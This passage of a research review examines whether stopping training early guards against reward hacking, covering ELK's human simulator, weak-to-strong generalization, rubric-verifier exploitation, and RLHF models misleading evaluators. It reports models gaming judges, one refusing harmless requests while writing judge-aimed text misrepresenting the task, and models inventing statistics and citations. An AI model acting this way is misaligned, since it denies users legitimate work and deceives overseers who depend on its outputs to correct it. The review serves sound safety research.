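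In principle, an evaluator who knew exactly how often the system hid errors, and reasoned perfectly, could correct for the missing information on average. Lang and colleagues also tried accounting for the evaluator's limited view when learning the reward. In three of four test settings, this produced the optimal behavior where standard RLHF had not. In the fourth, where the installation had even odds of success and the evaluator was unsure how to interpret a log without error messages, the system still hid errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the system suppressed error messages, so the evaluator's choices left the reward for those two outcomes ambiguous.

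The theorem describes the system that RLHF favors in the limit of perfect optimization and unlimited data. It doesn't establish how quickly training approaches that system, so stopping early may end training before much harm occurs. But someone still has to choose when to stop, and they can't use the evaluator's score to decide if it rises throughout training.

### The human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, an Alignment Research Center report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), gives a reason why testing a model on held-out data can fail to catch such errors when the same people label the training and test data.

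*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* presents a thought experiment in which an AI system operates a vault to protect a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, people judge the predicted footage, and the system carries out plans that look good to them. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow. One of these could swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look fine.

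To predict the footage correctly, the system must somehow represent the tampering. Developers train a second component, called a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on situations simple enough for people to label confidently and hope that its answers will stay honest in harder ones.

Training could produce either of two reporters. A *direct translator* converts what the system has worked out into an answer that people understand. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions, and gives that answer. The two agree whenever people can tell what happened. When a plan fools people, the direct translator reports the theft, but the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

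If the labels are all correct, both reporters answer every training and test question correctly, so their scores are identical. If people make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher. For example, if people mislabeled 30 of 1,000 held-out questions, a perfect human simulator would score 100%, while a direct translator that always told the truth would score 97%.

The held-out error here measures disagreement with the labelers, unlike Prechelt's validation error. Suppose a reporter first learns to answer truthfully and later learns to copy the labelers' mistakes. Its held-out error would keep falling during the second stage, so a stopping rule would select the less truthful checkpoint.

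Training would not necessarily follow that order. Christiano and colleagues considered it plausible that a reporter would learn to translate directly, and said it wasn't obvious which kind of reporter training would produce. They wanted methods that work in the worst case, so they rejected any method for which they could describe a plausible failure. Their argument shows that these labels cannot rule out a human simulator, but not how likely one is.

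Exposing a human simulator requires information that the labelers lack. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrates this with two possible worlds. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has taken it but a hacked camera still shows it in place. The footage is identical, so a human simulator gives the same answers in both worlds, as would people labeling the footage.

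Christiano and colleagues considered asking a trusted person to operate the vault, try to fool other people and then label the result. The operator knows about the trick, so these labels would expose a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates an extremely thorough observer who checks for every trick a person could devise. That reporter would answer all the operator's questions correctly but miss tampering that relies on physics nobody understands. Better-informed labels therefore reduce the tampering that goes undetected, but in the worst case they don't eliminate it.

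### Stopping early does not change the path

Even with an evaluator that has no blind spots, early stopping can only select one of the checkpoints that training produces. If a flaw starts growing with the first update, every later checkpoint contains some of it.

To include such a flaw in the toy model, suppose training adds 6d points of benefit, flattery subtracts 2d points from the start, and other damage subtracts d². True quality is 6d − 2d − d², or 4d − d², the same curve as before. A perfect evaluator stops at d = 2, where quality peaks at 4 but flattery still subtracts 4 points. Stopping at d = 1 would halve the flattery but reduce quality to 3. Only the starting model has no added flattery, and using it means giving up all the benefits of training.

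An evaluator that can't see the flattery stops at d = 3. True quality there is 3, not far below the peak, but flattery now lowers it by 6 points. Overall quality can therefore stay fairly high while one flaw grows by half. That is acceptable only if the model's other improvements can compensate for the flaw. A more helpful writing style may make up for some flattery about a poem, but not for false reassurance about a medical symptom.

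If developers changed the reward so that flattery never grew, the curve would be 6d − d², which peaks at 9 points. That is more than twice the value at the best stopping point on the original path.

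## Do automated judges miss the damage in experiments?

Automated judges often miss the damage, and some give higher scores as it grows. In other experiments, a separate judge detected the decline early enough for developers to stop training. Whether a judge detected the damage depended largely on how much it had in common with the judge that guided training. Researchers could tell these cases apart because they also checked the model's outputs another way, such as by comparing them with correct answers or reading them themselves.

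### Learning a weaker model's mistakes

The clearest measurements come from older OpenAI experiments in which the team knew the correct answers. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when people supervise AI systems more capable than they are. They used a small language model in place of the people.

The team first trained the small model, the teacher, on correct answers. The teacher then labeled new questions, making some mistakes, and the team trained a larger model, the student, on those labels alone. They also trained another copy of the larger model on the correct answers to see how well it could do. All the models were from the GPT-4 family, and the largest model's initial training took about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest's.

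The tasks included 22 sets of language questions with two possible answers, on subjects such as ethics and common sense. Another task was to act as a reward model for ChatGPT's answers. The team measured success by the *performance gap recovered*:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct answers − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the larger model reaches 90% when trained on correct answers. A student that reaches 75% has recovered half the gap, while one that only copies its teacher stays at 60% and recovers none of it.

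Students almost always beat their teachers. On the language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap, although in reward modeling the usual figure was only about 10%. But when the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell, even before it had seen every training example once. The student was learning the pattern of its teacher's mistakes, since it could not have been memorizing examples through repetition.

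On the language tasks, using the correct answers to decide when to stop recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, and 10 points more than using the teacher's labels. Stopping by the teacher's labels therefore recovered roughly 5 points more than training to the end, a third of the gain from using the correct answers. In the example above, where the gap is 30 points wide, stopping by the teacher's labels would add about 1.5 points of accuracy, and stopping by the correct answers would add 4.5.

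Burns and colleagues described using the correct answers to decide when to stop training as cheating, because developers who need a weak supervisor don't have those answers. Their figures may also slightly overstate the benefit, because they chose the best stopping point using noisy scores. Still, the comparison shows that the weak supervisor's labels carried some information about when to stop, but stopping based on them missed most of the available benefit.

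The student agreed with its teacher more often than the teacher was right. They could agree on a correct answer only when the teacher was right, so some of their agreement must have been shared mistakes. A check based on the teacher's labels counts those mistakes as successes.

The effect was smaller in reward modeling, where using the correct answers to decide when to stop gained only about 5 points over training to the end. On the language tasks, the team also tried a *confidence loss*, which helped more than stopping at the right moment. This extra training term reinforces the student's own predictions even when they contradict the teacher. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the typical share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. It also made the choice of stopping evaluator less important. When student and teacher differed greatly in size, correct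 answers beat the teacher's labels as a stopping signal by 15 points under ordinary training, but by only about 5 with the confidence loss.

Larger students also copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller students did, but Burns and colleagues warned that this may not hold for human supervisors. A language model's training data probably contains little about how smaller models err, but it contains a vast amount of human writing, so human errors may be much easier for the model to imitate.

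### Why further training brings the mistakes back

Oh, Song and Yun (2025) later explained, in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, how a student can surpass its teacher and then fall back. They studied small image-recognition networks on artificial data. Some examples contained an easy clue to the right answer, some contained a hard clue that the teacher could not use, and some contained both.

When an example had both clues, the teacher relied on the easy one and labeled the example correctly. From these examples, the student also learned what the hard clue meant, so it could answer questions the teacher could not. But the teacher guessed on examples with only a hard clue and mislabeled many. Once the student fitted the correct labels well, the wrong ones had more influence on each update, and the student began to unlearn the hard clue. The team proved that the early improvement occurs, but offered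 this explanation of the later decline as an intuition.

In one experiment, the teacher was right about 85% of the time. A student trained on 20,000 of its labels soon became almost perfect, then got worse as it learned to reproduce the teacher's wrong labels. As with the human simulator, choosing a checkpoint by its agreement with the teacher would favor checkpoints that had copied the teacher's mistakes.

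Stopping early was not always necessary. With 2,000 examples, the student still beat its teacher at the end of training, and with 75 it stayed close to the teacher's level. The late decline occurred when training data were abundant, which is when developers might least expect overfitting.

Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, calculated how much stopping at the right time can reduce a student's error in a simplified network. If training never stops, the student ends up with exactly the teacher's error. At best, stopping reduces the error to about the square of the teacher's. On a scale where a network that always outputs zero has an error of 1, a teacher with an error of 0.01 could in principle produce a student with an error of about 0.0001.

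The best time to stop training depends on how complex the true pattern is, which someone without correct answers may not know. When the pattern has both simple and complex parts, the best stopping time can differ between them, because the student may start copying the teacher's mistakes before it has learned the more complex parts. No single checkpoint is then best on every part, even if the evaluator that chooses when to stop makes no mistakes.

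Developers can also improve the labels instead of looking for a better stopping point. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to teach one with 70 billion on grade-school math problems. Ordinary training recovered 7% of the performance gap. The team then had the teacher answer each question ten times and kept only the questions it answered consistently. With the best filter setting, the student recovered 99% of the gap.

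The filter removed many hard questions, so the team had the improved student answer them and added its most consistent answers to the training data. This raised the figure to 120.5%, so the final student did better than a copy trained on the correct answers. The percentages look large partly because the gap was less than 6 points. The student's accuracy rose from 75.2% to 81.5%.

A teacher that makes the same mistake ten times out of ten would still pass the filter, so this method leaves the most systematic errors in place.

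### A weak verifier that never signals a stop

Open-ended answers from chat assistants have no answer key, so developers increasingly score them with a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for one prompt. A rubric for a medical question might require the answer to name three symptoms and recommend seeing a doctor. A language model called a verifier checks which criteria the answer meets, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets the first and last scores 0.7.

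Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on rubrics for medical and scientific questions. In each field, they trained once with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. They also used a panel of three stronger models to grade the same answers with the same rubrics, and counted a criterion as met only if all three agreed. The panel's scores were not used in training.

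The weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on about 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while the strong verifier agreed on about 92% in both fields. These rates are for an untrained model's answers, and training then favored answers that exploited the verifier's mistakes.

To measure this, the team took the criteria that the verifier had newly marked as met since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier, and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end most of the apparent progress between checkpoints was false. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

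In every run, the training verifier's score peaked at the final checkpoint or within one checkpoint of it. But in the medical run with the weak verifier, the panel's score peaked at step 250 of about 475, and the weak verifier's score gave no sign that training should stop there.

The model's score also declined on HealthBench, a separate test that grades medical conversations against rubrics written by physicians. It rose from 0.214 before training to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this as a loss of a quarter of the gain, but the scores they list give about 19%. With the strong verifier, the HealthBench score rose to 0.319 at step 350 and then stayed roughly level.

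These results support part of the optimists' case. A developer who checked the panel's score and stopped at step 250 would have kept about 98% of the best HealthBench gain. One who noticed nothing and trained to the end would have kept about four-fifths of it. By this measure, the decline was gradual and stopping late did limited harm.

The two verifiers made similar kinds of mistakes, although the weak one made about seven times as many. Both accepted answers that met only part of a criterion or only addressed the right general topic, and both gave credit for things the answer never stated. A stronger verifier may therefore make many of the same kinds of errors as a weaker one, but less often. The count leaves out any mistake the panel shared, because the team could identify an error only when the panel disagreed with the verifier.

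### A stopping signal from the model's own probabilities

Running three judges at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues proposed a cheaper signal, the *self-internalization gap*. It measures how far the model has learned to write the same kind of answer without seeing the rubric as it would with the rubric.

To calculate the gap, the team showed the model a prompt together with its rubric and had it write ten answers. They then measured how likely the same model was to write those answers with the rubric and without it. For an answer o to prompt x with rubric C, the gap is

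[log π(o | x) − log π(o | x, C)] / number of tokens in o

where π is the probability the model gives to the answer, and tokens are the words or word fragments that make it up. The team averaged this over ten answers to each of 300 prompts.

The average gap should be zero or negative, because the answers come from the model that can see the rubric. If a typical token has a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, the gap is log(0.4/0.5), or about −0.22. As the gap moves toward zero, the model's answers without the rubric become more like its answers with it.

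This comparison is useful only if the answers written with the rubric are good by the rubric's standard. In the medical run with the weak verifier, the panel scored them between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training, while the model's ordinary answers never scored above 0.38. The model could therefore follow the rubric well when given it, so the team had a fairly stable target for comparison.

The gap closely tracked the panel's rubric score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97 across the four main runs. The two peaked within 100 steps of each other in every run. In the medical runs, a developer who kept the checkpoint with the best value of each signal would have stopped as follows:

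| Signal | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Training verifier's score | At or near the end | At or near the end |
| Panel's rubric score | Step 250 | Near the end |
| Self-internalization gap | Step 250 | Near the end |
| HealthBench | Step 200 | Step 350 |

The self-internalization gap can therefore replace the panel to catch a verifier that misreads the rubric, without needing an outside judge. It worked about as well in larger models. The gap reached its best value at the same step as the panel's highest score in the 14-billion-parameter model, and 75 steps before it in the 32-billion-parameter model.

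But the rubric defines the gap's target answers. If the rubric leaves out something important, an answer written to satisfy it may leave that out too, and the gap can keep improving while true quality falls. The strong verifier's runs gave reason to worry about this.

### What the rubric leaves out

Training with the strong verifier looked successful on every rubric-based measure. Mahmoud and colleagues then compared the final medical model's answers to 500 prompts with those of the model before training. The three models on the judging panel chose the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but chose the original model on 78.4% when they judged without them.

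The judges' average ratings without rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The design of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight went to including something, such as a fact, a warning or a kind of formatting, and less than 9% went to being correct or avoiding something undesirable. It is much easier to list the facts a good answer should mention than all the ways an answer could mislead. During training, answers became nearly three times as long and made more claims, including more false ones.

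This shared error comes from the instructions. The verifier, the panel and the self-internalization gap all used the same rubrics, so reading the rubrics more accurately could not reveal the problem. HealthBench was independent in most respects, with different authors and prompts, but it had a similar bias because about 76% of its weight also rewarded the presence of something.

The ratings without rubrics also measure true quality only indirectly. The team told these judges to count false claims and to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one, which encouraged them to penalize the kind of answer rubric training had produced. On HealthBench's prompts, the disagreement was much smaller, and the overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. The size of the decline therefore depends on the questions and probably on how the judges were instructed. Still, a longer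 medical answer with more false claims is hard to defend as an improvement.

Training with the stronger verifier did less damage. In medicine, the overall rating without rubrics fell by about 2.3 points after training with the weak verifier and by about 1 point with the strong one. In science, the declines were about 1.7 and 0.3 points. Yet in all four runs, the final model lost to the original more often than it won. A developer who judged progress only by rubrics would have kept training with the strong verifier, even though comparing answers without rubrics gave reason to reject the final checkpoint.

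Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so the exact stopping points could differ in a repeat. They also acknowledged that their panel might make some of the same mistakes as the verifiers. In another experiment published the same year, a gold judge was fooled.

### When the gold judge is fooled too

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adapted the gold-judge design of Gao and colleagues to newer models. Its gold judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which Mahmoud's team used as its strong verifier. The gold judge scored answers on a scale from 0 to 9, and the team trained smaller judges to predict those scores. They then used the smaller judges as evaluators to train three assistants with between 4 and 8 billion parameters. At successive checkpoints, the gold judge scored the assistants' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

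Some of the smaller judges gave a score without first writing out any reasoning. Most assistants trained with these judges eventually earned the highest possible score from them. The gold judge's score rose at first and then fell sharply. Larger training judges raised the peak and delayed the fall, but neither the largest, with 14 billion parameters, nor a KL penalty prevented it.

Early stopping would have worked here largely as optimists expect, at least by the gold judge's scores. The problem appeared in those scores but not in the training judge's, so a developer could have returned to the checkpoint with the highest gold score.

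The team also trained judges to reason before giving a score. These judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, then to match its scores. When reasoning judges with 4 or 8 billion parameters guided the assistants' training, the gold judge's score for the assistants rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and much faster after that. A developer following the gold score would have considered the training very successful and kept one of the last checkpoints.

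An assistant built on Llama 3.1 became nearly useless while its scores approached the maximum. When the researchers read its answers, they found that it was refusing ordinary, harmless requests. Around each refusal, it wrote text aimed at the judge that misrepresented what the task allowed and praised the answer. The researchers found the same strategy in all of the more than 100 examples they inspected.

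Preliminary runs had produced answers crafted to win high scores, so the gold judge's instructions already told it to treat such answers as very poor. After finding the new strategy, Liu and colleagues changed the instructions several times and described the strategy more specifically, but the gold judge still failed to detect it.

A second judge, GPT-4.1, did no better, even though it had played no part in training and the prompts and scoring method were different. It compared the assistant's answers with another model's on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark. On creative writing, the assistant beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time and ranked above much more capable models. It scored only 39% on the benchmark's harder technical prompts, but a later assistant, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, learned a related strategy and scored 86% on them.

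Both judges rated damage as improvement, which is the worst case in the toy model. Gao and colleagues had considered their models too weak to actively manipulate a proxy. In this experiment, however, an 8-billion-parameter assistant manipulated a gold judge with about 120 billion parameters.

### Why one gold judge noticed and the same judge later did not

The gold judge was the same in all these runs, so its overall ability cannot explain the difference. Its agreement with the training judges doesn't explain it well either. On a fixed set of answers, where 100 means perfect agreement, the 14-billion-parameter judge that gave immediate scores reached 87.8 and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached 85.9. Yet the assistants trained with the 14-billion-parameter judge got visibly worse by the gold judge's standard, while an assistant trained with the reasoning judge learned to fool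 the gold judge.

How the judges learned to reason mattered more. Liu and colleagues trained another 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge to match the gold judge's scores without showing it the gold judge's reasoning. Its agreement was almost the same, at 85.1. This time the gold judge's scores showed the decline, as they had with the judges that gave immediate scores.

One plausible explanation is that a judge that imitates the gold judge's reasoning also inherits its weaknesses, so an assistant that learns to persuade the imitation also learns to persuade the original. The experiment doesn't prove this, because learning from the reasoning may also have improved the training judge in other ways. Inheritance also can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4.1 was fooled even though it supplied no reasoning for the training judge to imitate, so some of the weaknesses seem to be common among language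 models.

Developers want a training judge that closely resembles their best evaluator, because it makes fewer mistakes for training to exploit. But the closer the resemblance, the less able that evaluator may be to detect the mistakes that remain. In these experiments, training with a worse judge led to an earlier decline that showed up in the gold judge's scores, while a better training judge led to a failure that the gold judge scored as success.

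### What a short human look can catch

The strong judge's scores gave no reason to stop training, but reading a few answers revealed the problem. One training run took about 120 hours on 64 GPUs, half of which ran the reasoning judge. A person can read a hundred short answers in an afternoon. For this kind of failure, developers would gain a great deal by reading samples before they trust a rising score.

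It also matters when developers read the answers. The gold judge's score began to climb quickly only after 700 to 1,000 steps, which suggests that the assistant found its most effective strategy around then. Someone who read answers at step 500 and found nothing wrong might have approved the rest of the run. Developers therefore need to read answers again before they choose a checkpoint, especially after an unexpectedly sharp improvement.

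A small sample also works best when the fault is common. If a fault appears in a share p of answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in n answers is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A reader of 100 answers has a 99% chance of seeing a fault that affects 5% of answers, a 63% chance if it affects 1%, and less than a 10% chance if it affects one in a thousand. The strategy in Liu's experiment appeared in every answer the researchers inspected, so a handful would have been enough.

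Most importantly, the reader has to recognize the fault. Anyone can see that an assistant has refused to write an essay about good habits. A reader of Mahmoud's medical answers would notice that they had become much longer, but might need medical training to spot the additional false claims. In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, the student's mistakes were wrong answers to short questions, which a reader who didn't know the right answers would have struggled to detect.

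## Are human evaluators misled by persuasive errors?

People already miss errors in difficult work, but critics of early stopping claim that training on human approval makes a model's errors more convincing, so people miss more of them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with real evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* and found the effect. Other researchers later discovered serious problems in how the team had trained its models.

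### A before-and-after test with people

The team used two tasks with known answers. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage from QuALITY, a reading comprehension dataset, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem from the APPS benchmark. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem, about 34 on average.

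For the reading task, the team trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 against two reward models. One had learned from people's verdicts on arguments about such questions, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, the team had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people usually checked a program by writing two or three simple tests, so the team rewarded a 7-billion-parameter coding model for writing programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This reward's correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation between two people's verdicts (0.63).

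The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 engineering and computer science students who knew Python. They had three minutes to judge a reading answer, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

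The team then compared these verdicts with the correct answers. They measured the *false positive rate*, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct, on questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Training reward | Rise in overall approval | False positives before RLHF | False positives after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
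| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs became hardly any more accurate. Wen's team reported that false positives rose by 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming, but these figures are percentage points. In relative terms, evaluators accepted wrong outputs about 60% more often on both tasks.

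Carelessness doesn't explain the increase in evaluators' mistakes. They used the full three minutes on answers to reading questions from the model both before and after RLHF, and they spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF and tested them a little more. The increase wasn't due to a few gullible people either, since 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more mistakes when judging the model's output after RLHF.

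The evaluators' explanations showed what had fooled them. Before RLHF, the reading model often invented irrelevant evidence or argued for both answers, but afterwards it invented plausible statistics and consistently defended the wrong answer. After RLHF, programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the programs tended to pass. In one case, a program written after RLHF passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program passed 58% of them but failed the evaluator's first test.

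### Why approval would set the stopping point too late

If these results hold more widely, then as training proceeds, human approval becomes less useful for deciding when to stop. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and evaluators always accept 70% of the correct ones. If they accept 41% of the wrong answers at first, overall approval is 55.5%. If they later accept 65% of the wrong answers, approval rises to 67.5% without any gain in accuracy. Even if every answer were wrong by then, approval would be 65%, still well above the initial 55.5%.

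Approval also becomes less sensitive to a decline in accuracy. At the start of this example, a 10-point fall in accuracy would lower approval by 2.9 points. After training, the same fall would lower it by only half a point, because evaluators accept wrong answers almost as often as correct ones. With 250 answers per checkpoint, chance typically moves approval by about 3 points. Developers would see approval rise and then level off, with no drop to prompt them to stop.

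The programming task shows how evaluators' verdicts can contain the same error as the reward. Each depended on a few simple tests, so training programs to pass the reward's tests also helped them pass the evaluators' tests.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models directly on the correct answers. Accuracy improved, and false positives rose much less. But human approval rose only slightly or fell, partly because training had not rewarded the reading model for explaining its answers well. Human approval therefore increased more for models that had become persuasive than for models that had become accurate.

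However, the team tested only the models before and after RLHF, so the experiment doesn't show whether an earlier checkpoint would have been better or whether human evaluators' approval would ever have fallen.

### A reward model that never saw the story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argued that bugs may explain much of the result. They had wanted to build on the experiment, but when they ran its code for the reading task, their trained models chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the published starting model chose B for 88.5% of questions.

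Chandna and colleagues traced this to missing text. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them to fewer than 500 before passing them to the model. When the researchers had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, it judged that 86% to 88% no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The reward models scored answers without the passage, and the task-specific one was also trained without it.

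These omissions made reward hacking likely. The model usually couldn't work out the correct answer, and the reward model couldn't recognize it. Training could still reward an argument for sounding convincing, and the reward model didn't penalize invented quotations because it had no text to compare them with.

The problems in the programming task were milder. The study's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. The critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on programming.

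### What the corrected experiment found

Chandna and colleagues then reran the reading experiment with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy now rose along with the reward during training, from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%.

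They also restored the missing-text problem while keeping the newer model and prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage mattered. But they did not see the reward hacking they had reproduced with the original code, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that the missing text was entirely responsible for the reward hacking. The change of model or prompts must also have helped remove it, which suggests that the original result is fragile in more than one way.

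The corrected experiment had no human evaluators, so it didn't test the effect on people. A model whose accuracy stays near chance can still learn to argue more convincingly, which is the effect Wen's team had reported. Chandna's team also didn't retrain models with the task-specific reward or on the programming task. Each long-passage run needed eight high-end GPUs for about three days, which strained an academic budget.

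The critics accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They say this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback, and they think it plausible that future models will mislead hired evaluators too. But they dispute that this experiment shows how often ordinary RLHF misleads people, and they believe the bugs inflated the effect.

The original team replied that it had limited the reward models' information by design, arguing that hired evaluators with little time can't check a long article and that judges in earlier experiments hadn't seen the full text either. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other aids, such as a tool for verifying quotations. They also complained that the paper never discussed the omission. An appendix table lists the task-specific reward model's inputs without the passage, but a reader could easily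 miss this. The original team maintains that the deception was unintended, because it never prompted its models to deceive, trained them on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception.

The critique doesn't invalidate the human measurements, whatever the team intended. The evaluators had the passage that the reward model lacked, and they still accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained. The experiment therefore shows that persuasive habits learned from a poorly informed training evaluator can also fool a better-informed person with little time. It gives much less reason to expect the same from a system that shows its models the evidence.

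### Other evidence that training makes errors harder to catch

A second human study supports the critics more directly on the choice between models. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers who couldn't see the products' features. A larger language model played the shoppers and rated each conversation as soon as it ended. The team scored the real outcome as 0 if the shopper bought nothing, −1 if the product lacked a required feature, and up to 1, depending on price, if the product was suitable. As training continued, satisfaction rose steadily while the real outcome worsened just as steadily and eventually became negative, so a developer watching only satisfaction would have had no reason to stop.

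The team then had 200 people each shop with one of two trained chatbots. The first had learned from immediate ratings, and the second from ratings that the simulated customers gave after seeing how a purchase turned out.

| Result with human shoppers | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating just after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
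| Real outcome (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Shoppers rated the two chatbots almost equally until they learned whether the products met their needs, so their immediate ratings were little help in choosing between the chatbots. But the shoppers depended on the chatbot for the facts, much like the evaluator who sees only an installation log. The study shows that people can't detect false claims they have no way to check, but it doesn't show that a persuasive argument can overcome evidence in front of them. It also didn't test the untrained chatbot with human shoppers, so it doesn't measure how much harder the errors became to notice after training.

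*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a shopping test. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the highest satisfaction rating, but the model also made more unverified claims and more often used true statements to give a false impression. Approval rose along with misleading language, but the study did not test whether people could still spot it.

Invented citations are another error that looks like good work to anyone who doesn't check. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compared models before and after *post-training*, the stages that turn a model trained on raw text into an assistant. Across 900 questions about law, science and medicine, the rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. A simple preference model using only surface features of citations preferred the post-trained output 86% of the time, mainly because it contained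 more citations. But models may instead invent citations because post-training teaches them to follow instructions, including requests for sources. The experiment didn't vary the training reward or include human evaluators, so Naboulsi considers reward hacking possible but unproven.

Training can also make work harder to check even when it doesn't reward approval. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on grade-school math and rewarded only correct final answers. Its accuracy improved, but its solutions grew long and eventually became almost unintelligible. Contractors given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them. If developers had relied on those contractors to decide when to stop, they might have ended training while the model was still improving.

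The same team also rewarded a model for wrong solutions that a much smaller model would accept. Over successive rounds, people found the model's mistakes harder to spot, even though training never used human verdicts. This was a pilot study with acknowledged design flaws, and the researchers deliberately trained the model to deceive. Still, like the reading experiment, it suggests that a model can learn to fool people by training against an automated evaluator.

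### Would more time, expertise or AI help restore accuracy?

More time should help when the evidence is available. The correct answers in QuALITY come from groups of three to five people who worked without a time limit. But those people were answering the questions, not judging a model trained to argue for the wrong answer. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit or compare evaluators of different ability, so they couldn't say how much a longer limit or more capable evaluators would have reduced the effect. In the shopping study, extra time wouldn't have helped without information about the products.

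Researchers have tested AI help more thoroughly. One common method is *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. Studies usually compare debate with a single AI adviser arguing for one answer, which resembles an RLHF evaluator reading one persuasive response.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with a single adviser as ways to help people judge claims about COVID-19. Debate raised people's accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with the adviser fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. The adviser tended to make people more confident whether they were right or wrong.

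Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found the same contrast on unfamiliar topics in science and technology. They deliberately included many people who began with false beliefs. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, and a weighted vote among several judges raised it from 45.8% to 65.3%. A single adviser produced no improvement. The gains are useful, but 57.6% is not far above guessing between two statements.

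Hearing the other side may help people even without a full debate. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), half of the AI's answers were wrong. When people saw only reasons to believe an answer, a large share of the answers they accepted were wrong. That share was lowest when they saw reasons for and against.

Rhetorical tricks can still sway people judging a debate. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. In some debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as unnecessary jargon or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it was right or wrong. Each of the four kinds of trick appeared to help by 7 to 11 points, but the study had too few judges per trick to establish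 an effect for any one of them. The team kept only tricks that changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so ordinary debates may contain less effective ones.

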